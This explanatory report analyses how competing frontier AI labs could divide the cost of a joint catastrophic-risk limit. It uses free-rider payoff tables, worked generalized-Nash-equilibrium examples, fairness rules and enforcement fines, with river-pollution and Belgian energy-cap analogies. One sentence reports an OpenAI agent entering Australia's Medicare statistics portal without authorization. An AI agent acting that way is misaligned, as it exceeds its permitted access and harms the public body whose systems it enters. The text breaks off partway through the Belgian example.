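# Who Bears the Cost of a Shared Safety Limit Among Competing AI Developers

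## The question and the ideas it needs

Companies that build advanced AI create risks for everyone, and any limit on those risks costs the companies something. Burden sharing is the division of that cost among the parties. The term is familiar from military alliances and climate treaties, where many governments want the same result but each would prefer that others pay for it. Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, now face the same problem, as do the states where they work.

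Suppose that three such companies, or labs, agree to keep their combined risk of causing a catastrophe at or below 3 percent a year. At its present speed each lab adds about 1.5 percentage points, for a total of roughly 4.5, so together they must cut 1.5 points. Every lab could slow down enough to cut its own risk by half a point, or one lab could stop work altogether while the other two carried on as before. Both plans satisfy the agreement, and each lab has an obvious reason to prefer a plan in which the others slow down.

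The ceiling in this example is a shared safety constraint, a limit on the combined conduct of several developers or states, so the more of it one uses, the less is left for the others. Many proposed limits instead apply to each developer separately. *How to pace the US frontier*, an AI Futures Project plan for slowing American AI development, gives the example of requiring each company to incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month, meaning risk of human extinction or a comparably final disaster. Three companies just under that limit produce almost 3 percent a month between them, and a fourth raises the total to almost 4 percent without any company breaking the rule. Under a shared limit, the fourth company's share would have to come from the other three.

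A cap on each company determines each one's share of the burden, but it does not make the shares equal. A company whose models are already close to the cap has to slow down now, while one a year behind may not be affected at all. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that, on reaching its ceiling, slows just enough to stay there and moves the computing power this frees into safety research.

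### Splitting the cost and accepting the limit

People who argue about who should slow down are often arguing both about how the parties split the cost once a limit binds them and about whether they will support a limit and keep to it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump stood in the way of slowing down together. Those obstacles would remain even if the cost could be divided perfectly fairly.

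The answers do affect each other. A lab with a large share of the burden has more reason to refuse the limit or to cheat, and a lab that would lose little by walking away can bargain for a smaller share. But a limit may collapse even when the burden is divided fairly, and it may last for years under a lopsided division if the lab with the largest share would also lose the most without the limit.

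### What the parties give up

Careful development takes money and staff. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists the work of collecting and curating data, testing systems, studying their social effects and making them reliable. A safer product may also perform worse, as when a maker caps the speed of a self-driving car. A company gives up all the revenue from a product it declines to build, such as a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties. Care also takes time, which is expensive if being first to market is worth a lot. Sometimes it is worth less, because late entrants can profit from the front-runner's research and from a clearer view of the market. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and present their analysis as a pessimistic case, in which the first company has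 at least a moderate advantage.

Computing power, or compute, is a frontier developer's main input. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) works out where extra compute for safety would have to come from. A lab uses its chips to serve customers, to make models stronger (capability research) and to make them safer, so more compute for safety means less for one of the other two. If the compute comes from serving customers, they get less service, but stronger models still arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, customers wait longer for stronger models. Either way, part of the burden of a shared safety limit falls on customers, who were not party to the agreement.

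The cost to customers can be large. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes an illustrative scenario in which a regulator promises a monthly risk ceiling close to 1 percent and a delay of no more than twelve months. Under one policy that keeps both promises, customers lose 13 percent of the value of their AI services over five years. They lose all of it over the first two years, because all the compute goes to research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk and on an assumed productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

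Actual pledges of compute have been smaller. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over the following four years, to aligning superintelligent AI (making such systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Gan also cites Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

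Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a recent example of a company bearing several costs at once. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on its successors. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one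 frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. How much a lab loses by waiting depends on whether its rivals wait too. If every lab waits six weeks, revenue and benefits arrive later but the labs' relative positions stay the same. A lab that waits alone also loses six weeks relative to its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, could therefore argue that coordinated pacing, meaning slowing capabilities development so that safety work keeps up, would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

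It is hard to establish from outside how much a company has sacrificed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the November delay was announced, suggesting that investors did not see the delay as a loss. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and weekend rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have raised the price.

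### What is shared about the risk

Labs have some reason to bear these costs even without a law, because they can suffer from one another's accidents. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise assumes that a disaster permanently ends the profits of both firms in its model. A lab that slows down therefore protects its rivals as well as itself, but it remains exposed to the risks they continue to create. Neither model counts losses to anyone else, so a safety limit that suited all the labs perfectly could still be too loose for the public.

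A scandal at one company can also hurt others in the industry. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports an experiment with 720 participants in which one chatbot's immoral actions lowered people's moral opinion of chatbots in general. The experiment measured attitudes, not sales, and a minor failure might well send customers to a competitor. But governments tend to write rules for a whole industry. After an OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, without authorization, the prime minister announced that AI companies would have to report such incidents and that a new regulator would be able to penalize them. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report, so this particular burden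 may be light.

### Why each lab would rather the others paid

Economists call safety from a shared catastrophe a public good, because nobody can shut others out of it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Evonomics' *The free rider problem* gives the example of a fireworks display, which everyone nearby can watch whether or not they paid. The room under a joint ceiling is different because whatever one lab uses is gone for the others. It resembles a common pasture, which any one herder can overgraze, leaving less for the rest.

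Free-riding means benefiting from the safety that others provide while contributing little or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two ways of contributing to a public good. One is to give up resources, as volunteers for an army do, and the other is to restrain oneself, as polluters do when they limit their emissions. A lab can do both, by funding safety research that others may use and by slowing its own work. In both cases it bears the whole burden of its contribution and receives only part of the benefit.

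Each of the three labs from the beginning can either make its half-point cut in risk or keep its speed. A lab gives up 3 units to make a cut, counting both the expense and its lost lead. Every cut is worth 2 units to each of the three labs, including the one that makes it. The table gives the result for any one lab, depending on what the other two do.

| | Both others slow | One other slows | Neither slows |
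|---|---|---|---|
| This lab slows | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| This lab keeps its speed | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In every column the lab does better by one unit if it keeps its speed. The other two labs face the same numbers, so no lab slows and each ends with 0, although each could have had 3 if all three had slowed. The outcome in which no lab slows is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The outcome in which all three slow is better for every lab, but it is not an equilibrium, because any one lab could get 4 by keeping its speed while the others slow. Games with this structure are many-party versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

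*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of the labs, likewise describes each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

The outcome depends on the payoffs in the table. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that help labs cooperate, and four of them correspond to these payoffs. Cooperation is easier when the labs gain a lot by all slowing (the 3), when a lab that slows alone loses little (the −1), when a lab that keeps going while the others slow gains little (the 4), and when everyone suffers badly if no lab slows (the 0). The fifth condition is trust between the labs, which concerns what each expects the others to do.

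In the last of the four, racing by all three labs is so dangerous that each ends with −5 instead of 0. A lab facing two fast rivals then does better to slow down, even alone, because it gets −1 instead of −5. Once one lab has slowed, each of the others still does better to keep its speed. In equilibrium, exactly one lab slows and the other two free-ride on it, but the payoffs don't determine which lab slows. The greater danger therefore produces some safety, but also a dispute over which lab should slow down. This supports the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's point that free-riding can also arise outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, in situations where some party finds it worthwhile to contribute.

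Now suppose a government enforces the 3 percent ceiling. The labs can no longer all keep their speed, but they still compete over how to divide the allowance. Two of them could use all of it, at 1.5 points each, forcing the third to stop. Because each lab's permitted choices now depend on what the others do, this is a shared-constraint game, the subject of the next section.

Later sections take up cases as different as river pollution, military alliances and AI safety laws. Four questions make them comparable:

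1. What is the limit, and does it bind each party separately or only their total?
2. Who sets the shares? A treaty formula, a regulator or a round of bargaining can do it, and where nobody does, the shares fall out of what each party happens to choose.
3. What does each party give up, whether in money, compute, time, revenue or its lead over rivals, and how much of that does it pass on to customers and others outside the agreement?
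4. What stops a party from leaving the cost to the others? Inspection and fines are possible answers, and so are retaliation by rivals and a party's own fear of the disaster.

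## Two labs under one limit: a worked example

A shared-constraint game with only two labs can be solved by hand. Lab 1 chooses a speed x and lab 2 a speed y, and each unit of speed uses one unit of a joint risk allowance. Lab 1's payoff is 10x − x²/2 and lab 2's is 6y − y²/2. For now, we treat both as money in the same currency. Extra speed is worth less the faster a lab already goes. Lab 1 gains at a rate of 10 per unit at a speed of zero, 6 per unit at a speed of 4, and nothing at a speed of 10. Without the limit, lab 1 would choose a speed of 10 and earn 50, and lab 2 would choose 6 and earn 18.

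Their combined speed would then be 16. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at x + y ≤ 10, so the labs must give up 6 units of speed between them. The payoffs leave out any benefit to the labs from a lower risk of catastrophe, so neither lab can gain from the limit. The example therefore shows how they divide the loss, but not why a lab might accept or reject the limit.

Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012), in *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games*, define such a game by a single set of permitted combinations of actions. Given what the others do, a player may take any action that keeps the combination in that set. Here the set contains every pair of speeds that adds up to 10 or less.

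In an ordinary game, the other players affect what you earn but not which options you have. The study of games in which they affect both began in economics. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, a survey by Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), traces these games to a 1952 paper by Gérard Debreu and a 1954 paper in which Kenneth Arrow and Debreu proved that a market economy can have an equilibrium. Arrow and Debreu needed players whose options depend on others because what a household can afford depends on prices and on the profits of the firms it partly owns. They called their model an abstract economy. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) proves that games with such constraints have an equilibrium and describes a process of gradual adjustment that leads to it. Engineers began applying these games to power lines and telephone networks in the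 1990s, and economists use the same mathematics to study polluters under a joint limit.

### Every split from (4, 6) to (10, 0)

A generalized Nash equilibrium is a pair of speeds within the joint limit from which neither lab can gain by changing its own speed while staying within the limit. To find these pairs, take each lab's problem separately. Lab 1 wants the largest possible 10x − x²/2, subject to x ≤ 10 − y. Attach a Lagrange multiplier λ₁ to the limit, a number that is zero when the limit does not bind and otherwise zero or positive. The first-order conditions for the two labs are then

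10 − x = λ₁ and 6 − y = λ₂.

The multiplier is the lab's shadow price, which is what the lab would gain from one more unit of room under the limit. At a speed of 7, lab 1's shadow price is 3, so it would gain about 0.3 from an extra tenth of a unit.

Lab 1 would go up to 10 if it could, so it takes whatever room lab 2 leaves, and the two speeds add up to 10. Substituting y = 10 − x into lab 2's condition gives λ₂ = x − 4. Neither shadow price can be negative, so x must lie between 4 and 10. Every split in that range is an equilibrium, because each lab would lose by slowing down and would break the limit by speeding up. The two shadow prices always sum to 6, and moving from (4, 6) to (10, 0) shifts that sum from lab 1 to lab 2.

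The order in which the labs act may be enough to determine the outcome. If lab 1 can commit to a speed before lab 2 does, it takes all 10 units and earns 50, while lab 2 has to stop and earns nothing. If lab 2 commits first, it takes the 6 units it wants and leaves 4, and lab 1 earns 32. But if both are already running at full speed, 10 and 6, when the limit takes effect, the lab that responds later has the advantage. If lab 1 gives way first, it has to cut to 4, and lab 2 never has to slow down.

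Facchinei and Kanzow's survey opens with a game that has the same structure. One player wants all of a resource, the other wants half, and every split that gives the first player at least half is an equilibrium. Such ranges are normal in these games. Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026) point out in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* that most algorithms for solving these games return one equilibrium from the range, and that the starting point determines which. An engineer who picks a starting point for convenience therefore also decides how much each player gives up.

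### Weights and equal prices

Rosen's way of narrowing the range was to fix the ratio between the shadow prices. Give lab 1 a positive weight r₁ and lab 2 a positive weight r₂. A normalized equilibrium is a generalized Nash equilibrium at which r₁λ₁ = r₂λ₂. With the numbers of the example this becomes r₁(10 − x) = r₂(x − 4), so

x = (10r₁ + 4r₂) / (r₁ + r₂).

Lab 1's speed is a weighted average of the most it can get, 10, and the least, 4. A lab with a heavier weight can go faster and has a lower shadow price. Each equilibrium strictly between the two ends corresponds to some pair of weights. Reaching either end would require a weight of zero on one of the labs.

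With equal weights, both labs have the same shadow price, and the result is the variational equilibrium, named after the type of problem it solves, a variational inequality. (Some writers use "normalized" only for this case.) Setting 10 − x equal to x − 4 gives x = 7 and y = 3, with a common price of 3. Lab 1 earns 45.5 and lab 2 earns 13.5. Each earns 4.5 less than it did without the limit, a loss of 9 percent for lab 1 and 25 percent for lab 2.

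A market would lead to the same speeds. *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (Kulkarni, 2019) shows that when each player's payoff depends only on its own share, the variational equilibrium is the same as the outcome of perfect competition. If a seller offered room under the limit at 3 per unit, lab 1 would buy 7 units and lab 2 would buy 3, leaving none unsold. The labs would pay the seller 21 and 9, whereas in the shared-constraint game they pay nothing.

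A common price therefore determines the labs' speeds but not who bears the cost. Suppose the regulator gave all 10 units to lab 1 and allowed trade at the going price. Lab 1 would sell 3 units to lab 2 for a total of 9, so the speeds would still be 7 and 3. Lab 1 would finish with 54.5, more than it earned before the limit, and lab 2 would finish with 4.5.

### Whether equal prices are fair

Much of the technical literature treats the variational equilibrium as the fair one. *A distributed algorithm for average aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) calls it the fairest of the normalized equilibria because all players share the burden of meeting the joint limit equally. *Hierarchical Variational Inequality Problem for Noncooperative Game-Theoretic Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2025) still credits it with fairness and "larger social stability". Kulkarni and Shanbhag's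 *On the variational equilibrium as a refinement of the generalized Nash equilibrium* gives conditions under which it is a proper refinement, a principled way to choose from the larger set of generalized Nash equilibria. The main argument, as Kulkarni's 2019 paper summarizes it, is that an administrator must be able to tell players apart to charge them different prices, so if they are anonymous, only a uniform price is possible.

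That argument suits a network with thousands of users. It is weaker for frontier AI, where a regulator would deal with a handful of companies and know each one. There can also be good reasons for unequal prices. Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, simulated a person and a robot who carry a three-meter load together and must keep the right distance from each other. The robot can move twice as fast as the person. With equal prices on the shared constraint, the two make roughly equal efforts. When the person's price is only 5 percent of the total, the person walks straight to the goal and the robot takes the long way round. The same split of prices would give lab 1 a speed of 9.7 and lab 2 a speed of 0.3, which would be hard to defend unless lab 2 could slow down far more easily.

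Hall and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the variational equilibrium depends on how each lab's payoff is scaled. In the two-lab example, multiplying only lab 1's payoff by 3 doesn't change which speeds lab 1 prefers, so every split from (4, 6) to (10, 0) is still an equilibrium. But lab 1's shadow price becomes 3(10 − x), which equals lab 2's at x = 8.5, so the variational equilibrium moves from (7, 3) to (8.5, 1.5).

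Whether it should have moved depends on why the payoff tripled. If lab 1 had merely switched to a currency worth a third as much, nothing about the world would be different and the move would be absurd. If speed really had become three times as valuable to lab 1, there would be a case for giving it more room. The equations are the same either way. What separates the two situations is comparability, the extent to which one player's gains and losses can meaningfully be measured against another's, and Hall and colleagues take three grades of it from the theory of social choice:

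- Under non-comparability, one may multiply each lab's payoff by a positive factor of its own and add a constant of its own, and the decision must stay the same.
- Under unit comparability, the factor has to be the same for all the labs but the constants may differ. It then makes sense to say that lab 2 would gain more than lab 1 from an extra unit of room, but not that lab 2 is worse off.
- Under full comparability, the factor and the constant are both common, so levels of payoff can be compared as well as gains.

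The set of generalized Nash equilibria needs no comparability between labs, because it depends only on which of its own options each lab prefers. The variational equilibrium needs unit comparability. An earlier paper, *The Limits of “Fairness” of the Variational Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Hall, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025), proves both results. The later paper illustrates them with two identical electric cars that share one unit of charge. The variational equilibrium first gives each car half. When one driver's costs triple, that car's share rises to about 0.66, although the range of equilibria has not changed. If drivers care about the distance they can cover, a threefold difference in costs could simply reflect fuel economy, and Hall and colleagues ask whether anyone would really want the less efficient car to get more charge.

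Facchinei and Kanzow noticed this sensitivity in 2007. In their example, doubling the second player's payoff moves the variational equilibrium from (¾, ¼) to (⅔, ⅓), and they mention this shift as the reason for Rosen's weights. Hall and colleagues add the consequence for fairness, which is that choosing equal weights is already a judgment about how much each player's losses count.

Money works well as a common unit if the labs can pay each other. At (9, 1), a little more room under the limit is worth 5 per unit to lab 2, while giving it up costs lab 1 only 1 per unit. Both would gain from a sale, and they would keep trading until they reached (7, 3). Without payments, equal losses in money are much weaker evidence of equal burdens, because a loss of 4.5 may be an inconvenience for lab 1 and a threat to the survival of lab 2.

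A regulator who wanted equal prices would need to know each lab's payoff, and would learn most of it from the labs. If lab 1 triples its reported stakes and the regulator believes it, lab 1's true loss falls from 4.5 to about 1.1, and lab 2's rises from 4.5 to about 10.1. Lab 2 has the same incentive to exaggerate. If both triple their figures, the factors cancel and the split returns to (7, 3), but a lab that reports honestly while its rival exaggerates loses more. Hall and colleagues therefore want any planner who defends equal prices as fair to show that the players cannot manipulate the figures, that the assumed payoff functions can represent what the players really lose, and that there is enough information to put those losses on one scale. A regulator of frontier AI seems unlikely to meet the first condition soon, because outsiders can establish so little about what a lab has sacrificed.

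### Other rules for the same ten units

Hall and colleagues' own proposal is to choose a fairness rule openly, then pick whichever equilibrium does best by that rule. With a single joint limit this is a manageable search over the weights. With several limits at once it is still an unsolved problem in general, though they give a method for quadratic payoffs and linear limits. For the two labs, the rules lead to quite different results:

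| Rule | Speeds | Lab 1 loses | Lab 2 loses | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 moves first | (10, 0) | 0 | 18 (100%) | 50 |
| Equal shadow prices | (7, 3) | 4.5 (9%) | 4.5 (25%) | 59 |
| Proportional cuts | (6.25, 3.75) | 7.0 (14%) | 2.5 (14%) | 58.4 |
| Nash bargaining from zero | (5.7, 4.3) | 9.1 (18%) | 1.5 (8%) | 57.4 |
| Help the worse-off lab most | (4, 6) | 18 (36%) | 0 | 50 |

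Proportional cuts reduce both labs' speeds by 37.5 percent. With these payoff functions, each lab also loses the same percentage of its earnings. The regulator doesn't have to compare payoffs, only to know how fast each lab would have gone without the limit. Relying on those speeds is also a weakness, because a lab that expects the rule has a reason to speed up beforehand.

The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two labs' gains over a fallback, here a complete stop for both. At the solution, shifting a little room from one lab to the other would lower one payoff by the same percentage as it raised the other. Tripling lab 1's payoff triples the product at every split, so the best split doesn't change and lab 1 gains nothing by multiplying its figures. But the labs can still argue over the fallback. If they expected each lab to have a speed of 2 after a failed negotiation,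 the solution would move to roughly (5.5, 4.5).

The last rule in the table is maximin, a name associated with the philosopher John Rawls, and it makes the lowest payoff as high as possible. Lab 2 earns less than lab 1 at every equilibrium, so it gets all the room it wants and lab 1 bears the whole cost. This takes full comparability, because somebody has to say which lab is worse off. It also reverses the incentive to exaggerate. If lab 2 tripled its reported payoff, it would look better off than it is and would get only 3.4 units instead of 6. (In the electric-car example the players report costs, so there the driver who triples them looks worse off and gets more.)

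Maximin also depends on what we equalize. Protecting the lab with the lowest payoff gives (4, 6). Protecting the lab with the largest loss gives (7, 3), the same as equal prices, and protecting the lab with the largest percentage loss gives (6.25, 3.75), the same as proportional cuts. So two people who agree that the hardest-hit lab deserves the most protection may still disagree about which lab that is.

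Hall and colleagues find maximin compelling where the information it needs is meaningful and trustworthy, and think Nash bargaining fits cases where it is not. They therefore don't recommend always using the rule that needs the least comparability. This is sensible advice for an engineer with authority over a charging station, but among competing labs it may only shift the dispute to the choice of rule. Rules higher in the table favor lab 1 and lower ones favor lab 2, so each lab can work out which principle of fairness suits it before they start discussing principles.

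### When equal prices give the highest total

Equal prices can also be defended without appealing to fairness, because in the example they maximize the labs' combined payoff. Along the range of equilibria, that payoff is 10 + 14x − x², which peaks at 59 when x = 7. If one lab's shadow price were higher than the other's, moving a little room to that lab would raise its payoff by more than it lowered the other's. Hall and colleagues state that, in general, the variational equilibrium maximizes the sum of the payoffs when each player's payoff depends only on its own choice.

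Kulkarni proves that a somewhat weaker condition is enough. No player's action may change the combined payoff of all the others. With three labs, lab 1's speed may hurt lab 2 if it helps lab 3 by the same amount. With only two labs, there is no third lab to offset the effect, so the condition again means that neither lab's speed affects the other's payoff.

Competing labs are unlikely to satisfy it. Suppose that each unit of lab 1's speed reduces lab 2's payoff by two units, perhaps because lab 2 loses customers to lab 1's new models. Lab 2's payoff becomes 6y − y²/2 − 2x. Lab 2 doesn't control x, so its first-order condition is still 6 − y = λ₂. The equilibria are therefore unchanged, and the variational equilibrium is still (7, 3). But the combined payoff is now 10 + 12x − x², which is highest at (6, 4). A charge of 2 on each unit of lab 1's speed would make lab 1 take the damage into account,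 and equal prices would then lead to (6, 4) as well.

The total is only slightly higher there, 46 instead of 45, but the difference is large for lab 2, whose payoff rises from −0.5 to 4. Either kind of limit leaves lab 2 better off than no limit, under which lab 1 would run at 10 and lab 2 would end up with −2. Hall and colleagues find a similar gap in their charging game, where every driver's demand raises the price of electricity for the others.

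The losses can be far greater. Kulkarni defines efficiency as the total payoff at an equilibrium divided by the highest possible total, and considers payoffs that always rise with a player's own share, but never at an increasing rate. For both variational and generalized Nash equilibria, efficiency is 1 in the best case and zero in the worst. A simple two-player version of one of Kulkarni's examples shows how it can approach zero. Player A gets 0.01 from each unit it uses. Player B gets 0.02 from each unit it uses and 1 from each unit that A uses. Equal prices give everything to B, because B gains more than A from its own use, and the total payoff is 0.02 per unit. Giving everything to A would yield 1.01 per unit, so the efficiency is about 2 percent. Replacing 0.01 and 0.02 with smaller numbers can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

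Even in games where the variational equilibrium is efficient, other equilibria in the range may be very inefficient. If one player gets 1 from each unit and another gets 0.01, the second player holding every unit is still an equilibrium, because the first cannot take any without breaking the limit. Kulkarni regards this as a reason to prefer the variational equilibrium. The losses are smaller for the two labs. In the original version, the worst equilibria, at the two ends of the range, reach 85 percent of the best total. When lab 1's speed harms lab 2, the variational equilibrium reaches 98 percent of the best total and (10, 0) reaches 65 percent.

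Kulkarni suggests ways to rule out the extreme cases. One is to consider only games where the players' payoffs are not too different. If an extra unit of room always adds at least α and at most β to the total, whoever gets it, then every equilibrium achieves at least α/β of the best total. Another is a reserve price, a charge on every unit that drives out players who have little use for the resource, though too high a charge would drive out everyone. In the original two-lab example, a charge of 1 per unit narrows the range of lab 1's possible speeds from 4–10 to 5–9. A charge of 3 leaves only (7, 3), and the labs would then choose those speeds even without a joint limit.

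### Who holds the labs to the limit

Without such a charge, the analysis assumes that the labs obey the limit. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, neither lab can gain by changing its own speed within the limit, but a lab may still gain by breaking it. At (7, 3), lab 1 would gain 4.5 by going back to a speed of 10, and lab 2 would gain 4.5 by going back to 6.

For a related reason, the economist Tatsuro Ichiishi objected in 1983 that an abstract economy "is not a game", as Facchinei and Kanzow report. Neither lab can know which speeds it may choose until the other has chosen. If they choose at the same time, their speeds may add up to more than 10. Facchinei and Kanzow reply that players may well have some way to stay within the limit, and that the model is useful for designing rules even if nobody plays the game. In one of their examples, a telephone company calculates the equilibrium and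 sets the power on each of its lines accordingly. A regulator with direct control over the labs' computing power would be in a similar position.

Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2009) share some of the doubt about limits imposed from outside. For such cases they propose a stricter concept, the constrained Nash equilibrium, which is an equilibrium of the game without the limit that also satisfies the limit. The two labs have no such equilibrium, because without the limit they would run at 10 and 6, which exceeds it.

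Some penalty has to close the gap, but the regulator must assign each lab a share before it can penalize either one. If the labs run at 8 and 3, the total is too high, but the joint limit doesn't establish which lab is at fault. With shares of 7 and 3, a fine of 3 for each unit above a lab's share would hold both labs in place. With shares of 10 and 0, lab 1 would need no deterrent, but keeping lab 2 from starting up again would take a fine of 6 per unit. A uniform fine has to match the higher of the two shadow prices, which is lowest when they are equal. The regulator can therefore enforce (7, 3) with a smaller uniform fine than any other split, which seems a better argument for equal prices among a few well-known companies than the argument from fairness. If the regulator detects only half of all breaches, however, the fine has to be 6 per unit even with shares of 7 and 3.

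## Polluters under a joint limit: river basins and a world carbon budget

In the river basin game, a shared-constraint game that Alain Haurie and Jacek Krawczyk published in 1997, three firms on a river make the same product and release waste into the water. A local authority sets a maximum concentration of pollutants at two monitoring stations but gives no firm a limit of its own. Krawczyk (2005), in *Coupled constraint Nash equilibria in environmental games*, treats this as a model of nonpoint-source pollution, which enters a river from so many places that it is hard to trace to one polluter.

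### Three firms on a river

GAMS's *Equilibrium Problems with Shared Constraints*, a chapter in the manual of a mathematical modeling program, gives the data. All three firms sell at the same price, which starts at 3 and falls by 0.01 for every unit they produce between them. Firm 2's costs rise fastest as it expands. The firms also differ in how much waste they release per unit of output and in how much of that waste reaches each station. Combining these factors, one unit of output adds 3.25 units of pollution at the first station if firm 1 makes it, 1.25 if firm 2 does and 4.125 if firm 3 does. For outputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, the limit there is

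3.25x₁ + 1.25x₂ + 4.125x₃ ≤ 100.

The second station has the same limit, but pollution there stays below it in both equilibria in the table. GAMS reports the outputs at those equilibria, and the other figures can be calculated from its data.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output without a limit | 55.4 | 14.9 | 53.7 |
| Output with equal shadow prices | 21.1 | 16.0 | 2.7 |
| Output at another equilibrium | 0 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
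| Profit without a limit | 61.3 | 13.3 | 57.6 |
| Profit with equal shadow prices | 48.4 | 26.9 | 6.6 |
| Profit at the other equilibrium | 0 | 14.7 | 52.1 |

Without a limit, pollution at the first station would reach 420. At the variational equilibrium, where the shadow prices are equal, each firm would gain about 0.57 from one more unit of allowed pollution. Firm 3 uses more than four units of allowed pollution for each unit it makes, so its last unit of output has to earn 2.37, compared with only 0.72 for firm 2. Firm 3 therefore cuts its output by 95 percent and firm 1 by 62 percent, while firm 2 produces slightly more than it would without the limit.

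Firm 2's profit doubles because total output falls by two-thirds, which raises the price from 1.76 to 2.60, while firm 2 sells about as much as before. In the two-lab example, neither lab could gain from the limit because the labs did not compete for customers. Here, firm 2 would have good reason to support the limit, and the firms' customers would bear part of the cost.

The second equilibrium satisfies the same limit. GAMS computes the first equilibrium if the user includes a line requiring equal shadow prices, and the second if the user deletes that line. In the second, firm 1 produces nothing because firms 2 and 3 produce all the pollution the limit allows, and firm 3 keeps nine-tenths of its original profit. The firms' combined profit is 67, compared with 82 in the first equilibrium.

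### Charges in place of a joint limit

The authority can get the same outputs without a joint limit by charging each firm 0.57 for every unit of pollution it adds at the first station. Each firm then weighs the charge against its own profit, and the three choose outputs of 21.1, 16.0 and 2.7. But they pay the authority about 57 in total. Firm 1 keeps 8.9 of its 48.4 profit, firm 2 keeps 15.4 of its 26.9, and firm 3 keeps only 0.15 of its 6.6. Unless the authority returns some of the money, firm 3 has little reason to stay open.

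Boucekkine, Krawczyk and Vallée (2008), in *Towards an understanding of tradeoffs between regional wealth...*, describe a charge that the parties pay only if they jointly exceed the limit. On the river, every firm would pay 0.57 for each unit of total pollution above 100, whichever firm had caused the excess. At the variational equilibrium, a firm that produced more would pay at least as much in penalties as it gained from the extra output, so no firm would expand. The authority can favor a firm by dividing its rate by the firm's weight, so a weight of 2 halves the rate.

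With this penalty, the authority doesn't have to trace the pollution or assign shares, which the regulator in the two-lab example had to do before it could fine anyone. But all three firms pay when one of them goes over the limit. The penalty also doesn't fully determine how the firms split the limit. With the river data, outputs of 20.1, 22.2 and 1.7 are also stable, because firm 2 is already producing all it wants and the others would lose by going over the limit.

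To calculate the charge of 0.57 in advance, the authority would have to know every firm's costs. But it could instead find the ordinary charge per unit by trial and error, raising it whenever pollution at the first station was above 100 and lowering it whenever pollution was below 100.

### Flanders and Wallonia

Boucekkine and colleagues apply the same method to Belgium, where two regions, Flanders and Wallonia, share a national cap on energy use, which stands in for emissions. Around 2000, Wallonia used 33 percent of Belgium's energy to produce 24 percent of its value added, while Flanders used 61 percent to produce 57 percent. The model leaves out Brussels, which uses little energy. Wallonia was also poorer, with value added of about €48,300 per worker against €54,500 in Flanders. A regulator would probably make Wallonia cut more if it considered only energy efficiency, but Flanders if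 it considered only wealth.

In the model, the regulator makes its choice by setting the weights, which Boucekkine and colleagues call a "political instrument". They hold Wallonia's weight at 1, vary Flanders' from one-third to 3, and try caps between 150 million and 300 million barrels of oil equivalent. The two regions actually used about 256 million. Tightening the cap lowers both regions' revenue. A heavier weight for Flanders lets it use more energy and raises the shadow price that Wallonia faces.

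Surprisingly, favoring Wallonia, the less efficient region, raises revenue in both regions in the model. The model assumes that each region benefits from the other's production, and that Flanders benefits much more than Wallonia does, perhaps because it relies on Walloon coal and steel. With a cap of 200 million barrels and equal weights, the model's parameters imply that moving one barrel from Flanders to Wallonia costs Flanders about €10 directly but brings it about €44 through Wallonia's extra activity.

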